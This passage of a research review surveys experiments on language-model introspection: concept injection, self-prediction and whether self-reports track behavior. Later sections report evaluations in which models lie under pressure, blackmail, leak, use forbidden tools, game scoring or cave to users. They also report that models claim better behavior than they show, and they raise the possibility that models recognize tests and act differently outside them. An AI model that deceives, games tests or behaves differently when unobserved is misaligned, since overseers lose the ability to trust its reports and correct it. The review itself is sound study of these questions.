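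Finding the changed sentence may still require little self-knowledge. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a simple classifier to find that sentence from the model's activations. On an untrained network, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network and is easy to detect. Early in training, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end, the model was right 90% of the time. It had learned to report the trace, but that does not mean it could report subtler things, such as its reasons for an answer.

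Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may be detecting something odd rather than a change to their internal states. In an ordinary injection experiment, the two always occur together. To separate them, they added trials in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these trials injections too. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart.

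A model might represent its own state correctly without knowing what caused it, as a person can notice a low mood without knowing whether bad news or poor sleep caused it. Singh and colleagues accept this, but their main objection is that even a perfect score would not satisfy Lindsey's fourth criterion. A simple program could report "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, without representing anything about itself. The dispute over monkeys' uncertainty is also about whether success requires self-representation.

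Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection and introspection are compatible explanations. They count a report as introspective if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it and does more than translate it into words. By that standard, some models introspect on injections. Singh and colleagues' stricter standard also requires a second, separate process that represents the first, and they think evidence for this second process will have to come from inside the network.

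### How "no" becomes "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for such a process in Gemma-3-27B and found two kinds of component. "Gates" in the later layers push the model toward answering "no", and they are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to injections, each to its own range of patterns. When enough of them respond, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes". When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to the activity they have without an injection, detection fell from 40% to 10%.

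They also tested whether some concepts lead to "yes" only because their patterns point in a "yes" direction. If so, the opposite pattern should push toward "no". They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two patterns and, separately, the reverse of that difference. For 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection in both cases. A single "yes" direction therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it's still possible that an injection in any direction disturbs the model and makes it less sure of "no".

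Zou and colleagues found a similar split in their task. One group of components affected whether the model reported any change, and one or two others helped select the position. They combined the first group's activity from a trial with an injection at one position with the position-selecting components' activity from a trial with an injection at another. The model usually named the position from the second trial.

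These circuits combine evidence of a disturbance and use it to override a default answer, which is more than turning an injected concept directly into a word. It is less clear that they represent the disturbance as a fact about the model, since a system can compare a signal with a default, as a thermostat does, without representing itself.

### Detection that doesn't reach the answer

A model's answers can understate what it detects. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about an earlier injection, its probability of saying "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. But when they translated the activations of its later layers into words, treating each layer as if it were the last, they found a clear difference between the two cases. That difference faded in the final two or three layers.

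The model showed this ability when given the right prompt. After it had read a document explaining how a model might gain access to its earlier states, its probability of saying "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Other results suggest that the explanation didn't help by teaching the model where to look. The model did about as well when the prompt falsely said that the experimenters had retrained it. Its best accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

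Training may also teach models not to report changes they can detect. Developers often train chat models to deny having thoughts or feelings. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. They then trained a single fixed pattern that, when added to the model's activations, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Adding one pattern to an otherwise unchanged model is unlikely to create an ability from nothing, so Gemma probably already had much of the machinery for detecting these changes.

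### Reports on states nobody planted

Injections are unnatural, so success with them may not carry over to ordinary states. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were during ordinary conversations. To measure the states independently of these ratings, they compared each model's activations when told to act happy, for example, with its activations when told to act sad. They used the difference as a scale to measure the model's state at any moment.

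The ratings barely tracked the model's position on this scale before the question. Even where the two were clearly related, that position explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, while the position after the question explained nearly 14%. The question itself moved the model about three standard deviations along the scale, so its position had already changed by the time it answered. A question about the length of its last reply moved it just as far.

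Pushing a model toward "happy" usually raised its happiness rating, so the ratings did depend on the internal states to some extent. But a rating was more closely related to its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. Neither problem shrank as models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters. A scale based on acting happy may not measure a model's happiness, if it has any, but the results still count against treating the ratings as reliable readings of the states the scale does measure.

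Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, avoids this difficulty by asking models about states that occur naturally and that researchers can check exactly. Some models are divided into many "experts", small subnetworks, only a few of which process each token. A model's text doesn't show which experts it used, and a guess among 256 of them is nearly always wrong, but researchers can look up the answer. Geiping found that models could learn to report this and similar facts without losing other abilities. He compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection, but it would still be a form of self-modeling.

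### Does detection follow capability?

Of the models Lindsey tested, the two most capable, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the most injections, and he suggests that introspection may improve along with general intelligence. But capability did not strongly predict performance among the other models, which also differed in how Anthropic had trained them. Versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes did better than the released ones and sometimes raised many false alarms. All of these Claude models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

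In comparisons between developers, the more capable model does not do better either. Singh and colleagues point out that if detection rates measured introspection, Llama-3.1-70B would be substantially better at it than Lindsey's Claude. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six models. Gemma-3-27B succeeded, but a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model named the concept less often when asked about thoughts than when asked for any word.

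Hahami and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of model size by giving the sentence test to Llama models of three sizes. They then trained the models on the test. The middle and bottom rows below show averages across many layers and strengths, including some at which the models failed.

| | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer and strength, five sentences | 20% or less | about 65% | about 88% |
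| Average setting, ten sentences | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Average setting after training, ten sentences | 60.6% | 34.7% | 28.3% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time with five sentences and 10% with ten. Before training, larger models did better. Accuracy also rose with size in Gemma models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, though less regularly. But even the largest Llama model was not far above chance at an average setting. After training, the order reversed, and the smallest model had the highest average.

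In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect and name injected concepts. On concepts not used in training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from detecting 0.6% of injections to 85.5%, with no false alarms. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Llama's detection rate was 43% with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 70 billion. Size was a poor predictor across families, since a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters reached 91%.

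Gemma got better at detecting injections while its general capability fell. Its score dropped from 83% to 13% on a test of school mathematics and from 74% to 51% on a broad test of knowledge. Rivera and Africa recovered some of this loss by weakening the effect of the training slightly, and the model still detected every injection.

The trained models also learned only a narrow skill. They detected patterns that pointed in roughly the same directions as those in training, and almost never noticed other kinds. Detecting a pattern didn't help them resist it either. When Rivera and Africa injected patterns that favored a wrong answer, the trained models gave that answer *more* often than the originals did, partly because the originals often produced nonsense under strong injections while the trained models stayed fluent. A self-model is limited if it can produce reports but can't guide what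 the model does.

Macar and colleagues held size constant and varied the training by testing successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish each stage. The version trained only to predict text could not tell whether an injection had occurred, and neither could a later version that had also learned to imitate good replies. The ability first appeared when the model learned from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Training on pairs about any single subject worked to some extent, even when the subject was unrelated to minds or internal states. But Rubin and colleagues' model learned to find an altered sentence before any preference training, so such training matters for answering "yes" or "no" reliably but not for every form of detection.

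Size is therefore not the main cause of the differences between models. In a model of fixed size, changing the prompt or one activation pattern can raise detection by about 40 percentage points or more. Preference training has a smaller effect, but it can turn a model that can't tell whether anything was injected into one that sometimes can. Small models can also learn the task. These findings weaken the evidence from Claude, since Opus 4 and 4.1 may have done best because of their training rather than their intelligence.

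Teaching a small model to detect injected states with thousands of labeled examples does not show that small models would develop the ability without that training. Before such training, the larger models in a family usually did better at their best setting, and size may make it easier for ordinary training to produce the necessary circuits. On this evidence, larger models are more likely to detect injected states but are not certain to, and greater scale has not made models' ratings of their ordinary states more accurate.

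## Can language models predict their own behavior better than others can?

An experimenter can easily check a language model's predictions about its own behavior by asking what it would do in some situation, putting it in that situation and comparing its answer with what it does. But a correct prediction may come from knowing how language models usually behave, so experimenters also need to know how well an outsider could predict the same model.

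### What introspection requires

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature *T*, a token with score *z<sub>i</sub>* has the probability

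*p<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>.

If the only two candidates score 2 and 1, the model picks the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 66% at 1.5. The user chooses the temperature, and the model cannot look it up.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "high". The temperature affected the answer through the sentence, so these reports meet the definition of introspection. A later Gemini model, describing how it had written a poem, claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it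 could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan do not count this as introspection, because the model was probably imitating human writers.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too easy to meet. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused his report, but he has not introspected. They require privileged access, meaning that the process must be more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Gemini's reports fail this test because another model could read the same sentence.

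Song and colleagues also tested the temperature example on four newer models. The models nearly always answered "high" after being asked to write a crazy sentence and "low" after being asked to write a factual one. In a second test, they judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no model did better than chance. These results undermine the example even by Comșa and Shanahan's standard, which requires accuracy. But temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its scores, so a model without access to it could still have access to other states.

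A system can model itself without privileged access, meaning information about itself that outside observers lack. A woman can learn from her bank statements that she overspends, and act on it. But privileged access matters for the link between self-modeling and general capability, because a capable observer could learn the same thing from the same statements. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers were still debating in October 2026 whether language models have such access.

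### Predicting the next answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, looked for privileged access by training two models on the same facts about one model's behavior. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to predict features of its own short answers, such as the second character or whether a number it would write was odd or even. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of the Llama model's behavior. Neither model was allowed to write out its reasoning before predicting.

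On question sets left out of training, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, though more capable, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted GPT-4o's. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

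GPT-4o's predictions about itself changed when its behavior did, so it had not just memorized facts about itself. After the model could predict its own behavior, Binder and colleagues changed how it answered by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behavior. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

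Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" might internally arrive at "Fuji" and report the "u". Another model might arrive at a different mountain. Simulating itself would give a model an advantage over outsiders, but only for answers short enough to work out without writing. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting when hints or a user's doubts would change their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

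Without fine-tuning, these models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, even without fine-tuning, models did better on average at tasks about their own behavior than other models did (*p* = 0.021). Its test suite, Introspect-Bench, has four such tasks. A model predicts a particular word of its own reply, predicts how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning, identifies which of several similar questions led to one of its answers, or guesses a secret word from clues it wrote in another conversation.

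The dilemma task may overstate what models know about themselves. Naphade and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's choices after reasoning, *p*, with its predictions and with the choices it made without reasoning. They measured the distance to each, *q*, as

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

and found that the predictions were closer. But this measure heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning and 99% of the time without it. The distance between the two is 0.78, while a prediction of 50% would be only 0.08 away, despite showing no knowledge of what the model will choose. A request for a prediction could therefore improve the score just by making the model less extreme. Naphade and colleagues also found that such a request made a Qwen model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, which they think leads to a more careful answer.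 If so, the answer would resemble a reasoned one without being a prediction about the model itself.

### Comparing a model with its near twins

Even when a model clearly predicts itself better than an outside model does, the result can be misleading if the two models are very different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used for training.

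They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured its preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities it gave the sentences,

Δ = log P(*S*<sub>1</sub>) − log P(*S*<sub>2</sub>).

The other came from asking the model which sentence was better English. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

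Song and colleagues found that the more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model had no additional advantage in matching its own. The result was the same when the models chose which word should come next, even in nonsense sentences with no right answer, and when the researchers looked only at the largest models. A single model's answers and probabilities also agreed poorly, with correlations of at most 0.25.

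This makes it doubtful that models consult their own probabilities when they judge grammar, but they had little need to, because a model can judge which sentence is better English from what its training text says about grammar. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues also had not trained the models to predict their own behavior.

### Describing what training has instilled

Models can sometimes describe a tendency that nobody has described to them. In a 2025 experiment that Song and colleagues summarize, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then described their own code as insecure. Lederman and Mahowald report that models that had learned to make risky decisions could also describe that tendency. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on associations from their earlier training, in which unsafe code often appeared near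 descriptions of it as dangerous.

Random preferences make that explanation much less likely, because no earlier text links them to a description. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) trained models to give particular weights to different attributes when making decisions, and found that the models could report those weights accurately. Training the models to explain their decisions made the reports more accurate, including for decisions they had not learned through fine-tuning.

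Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used this design to look for a shared cause of decisions and reports. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character might be choosing between hotels, with random weights *p<sub>i</sub>* for distance, room size, noise and two other attributes. The model had to pick the hotel with the higher value of

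U = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*,

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the hotel's score on each attribute. The training examples showed which hotel the character would pick but never stated the weights. In a separate conversation, the model had to say how heavily it weighted each attribute.

A model can follow a preference consistently well before it can describe it accurately. Early in training, the weights implied by a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

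Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each with an accurate and an inaccurate reporter. They estimated how much each part of what a model had learned contributed to deciding and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means both tasks used the parts in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the parts most important for one task and measured how much of the model's behavior on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share.

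This is good evidence that accurate reports depended on some of the same mechanisms as the decisions, which is the kind of causal link that Comșa and Shanahan require. It is not evidence of privileged access, because the experimenters could estimate a model's weights from only 16 of its choices. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the method cannot yet show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

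### Nine tests of everyday tendencies

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether models know, without special training, how they tend to behave. They used nine behavioral evaluations and twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation measured how often a model showed a particular behavior in each of several conditions. In the test of giving in to users, the behavior was abandoning a correct answer when the user disagreed, and the conditions were academic subjects. A model with a good self-model could predict in which subjects it gives in most often. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the measured rates.

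| Behavior | Asked about itself | Asked about itself, shown the items | Asked about AI agents in general, shown the items | Average behavior of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Answering academic questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Giving in to a user who disagrees | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
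| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's policy as its agent | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

When the models saw only a description of the situation, their reports about themselves were almost useless for predicting their behavior. The reports were more accurate when the models saw the exact test items, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior just as well.

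Blandfort and Pawar also excluded cases in which a model's measured rates were too noisy or too constant to predict. The average of what the *other* models said about themselves after seeing the items predicted a model better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). When models were given their own measured results from other conditions, their self-predictions scored 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 when it predicted them from the same records. Models predicted themselves from their own records no better than they predicted other models from those models' records.

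Models consistently predicted better behavior when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On tests of harmful behavior, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. In every condition, every model said it would never use the forbidden tool, but gave more varied answers about AI agents in general.

### What the question about AI in general can rule out

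This control uses the same items but changes whom the question is about. If a model has useful information about itself, it should predict its own behavior better when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. Predictions were instead slightly better, by 0.03, when the question was about AI agents in general, and the 95% confidence interval included an advantage of at most 0.03 for the question about "you".

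A model could have self-knowledge and still score equally on both questions if it answers the general one by imagining what it would do itself. Blandfort and Pawar removed every "you" from the instructions before the question, and the two versions still did equally well. But the models still saw the items, and reading an item may lead a model to work out its own response. In one check, models predicted how another named model would score on academic questions, and their predictions matched their own scores better (0.28) than that model's (0.21).

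A different control deals with this problem better. If models relied heavily on self-knowledge, their answers should match their own behavior much better than other models' behavior. On the main test data, the correlation was 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior, so the answers contained very little information specific to the model giving them, whichever question prompted it.

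These controls cannot show why self-specific information is missing from the answers. A model might have the information but not report it, perhaps because training has taught it to deny bad behavior. Blandfort and Pawar tried ways of asking that let models admit to something indirectly. This brought no general improvement, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from misreporting.

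In some tests there was also little self-specific information to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's predictable variation that is specific to it as

1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. The share was only about 4% for academic questions, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 97% for breaking the airline's policy, so that test offers a better chance to find self-knowledge. In both airline tests, the question about the model itself did better than the general one by 0.20. This is the most favorable result for self-knowledge in the table, but each airline test had only seven conditions, so the difference could easily be chance.

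### Knowing what kind of system one is

Some of a model's accurate statements about itself reflect only information about the kind of model it is. For example, Binder and colleagues point out that when GPT-4o correctly identifies itself as GPT-4o, that information probably comes from its training or its instructions.

Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) measures a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances across several tasks. Comșa and Shanahan report that early models scored above chance but far below people. Binder and colleagues used the dataset to test models they had fine-tuned to predict their own answers. These models improved on a token-prediction task that resembled their training, but did not improve consistently on the other tasks.

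A model might also notice that a scenario looks artificial, as an outside reader could, without knowing how it would behave in a real one. Blandfort and Pawar note that their controls cannot detect whether a model has recognized a test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, never blackmailed anyone, leaked information or let anyone die in the 24 conditions that tested for these behaviors. They may be disposed to behave well, or they may have recognized the test. If they behave differently outside tests, even a perfect prediction of their test results would be a poor guide to how they ordinarily behave.

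### Why the experiments disagree

The positive and negative results partly concern different abilities. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior in the evaluations barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern.

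Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already computes its next answer while processing a prompt, so training only has to connect that computation to a report. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model gives in to users on legal questions, because that rate depends on many separate conversations. The random preferences in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment would also fit this explanation. They are lasting tendencies, but the model uses the same few weights in every decision, so they are available each time.

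Training a model on the rates of its own behaviors can help it predict itself, but the training also changes those behaviors, so its predictions may match its earlier behavior instead. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training made models better at predicting themselves on similar questions, with little consistent improvement elsewhere.

The disagreement over untrained models is harder to resolve. Introspect-Bench found a small advantage on mostly short, specific predictions, while Song and colleagues found none for grammar or word choice. Introspect-Bench used newer models and asked them directly about their behavior. But it did not compare each model with a nearly identical one, so the advantage could reflect differences between the models instead of privileged access.

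### What grows with scale

Larger models are sometimes better at narrow self-prediction after training. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself, far smaller than GPT-4o's or Llama 70B's. They suspect that it was not capable enough to simulate an answer and then extract a feature from it. In Atkinson and colleagues' first comparison, Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to make the right choices, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of what they chose.

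Restricting which layers training could change also made reports more accurate. The model with 14 billion parameters reported poorly when training could change its whole network, but much better when training could change only its first 10 to 20 layers. Atkinson and colleagues think that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce reports to use it. A larger model may be more likely to store it there, but experimenters can make a smaller one do so.

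Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable gain from scale in how accurately models report their everyday tendencies. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to report somewhat more accurately (*r* = 0.48), but this could be chance (*p* ≈ 0.12). A moderate benefit from scale is therefore still possible.

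Blandfort and Pawar conclude that scale brings "a better theory of AI" but not better self-knowledge. Their results support the claim about self-knowledge better than the claim about a theory of AI. When models saw the items and predicted what AI agents in general would do, the average correlation was 0.30 for the smaller models, 0.17 for frontier models without reasoning and 0.34 for frontier models with it. Reasoning clearly improved these predictions for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but not for Claude Sonnet 5, and without it the frontier models showed no advantage over the smaller ones.
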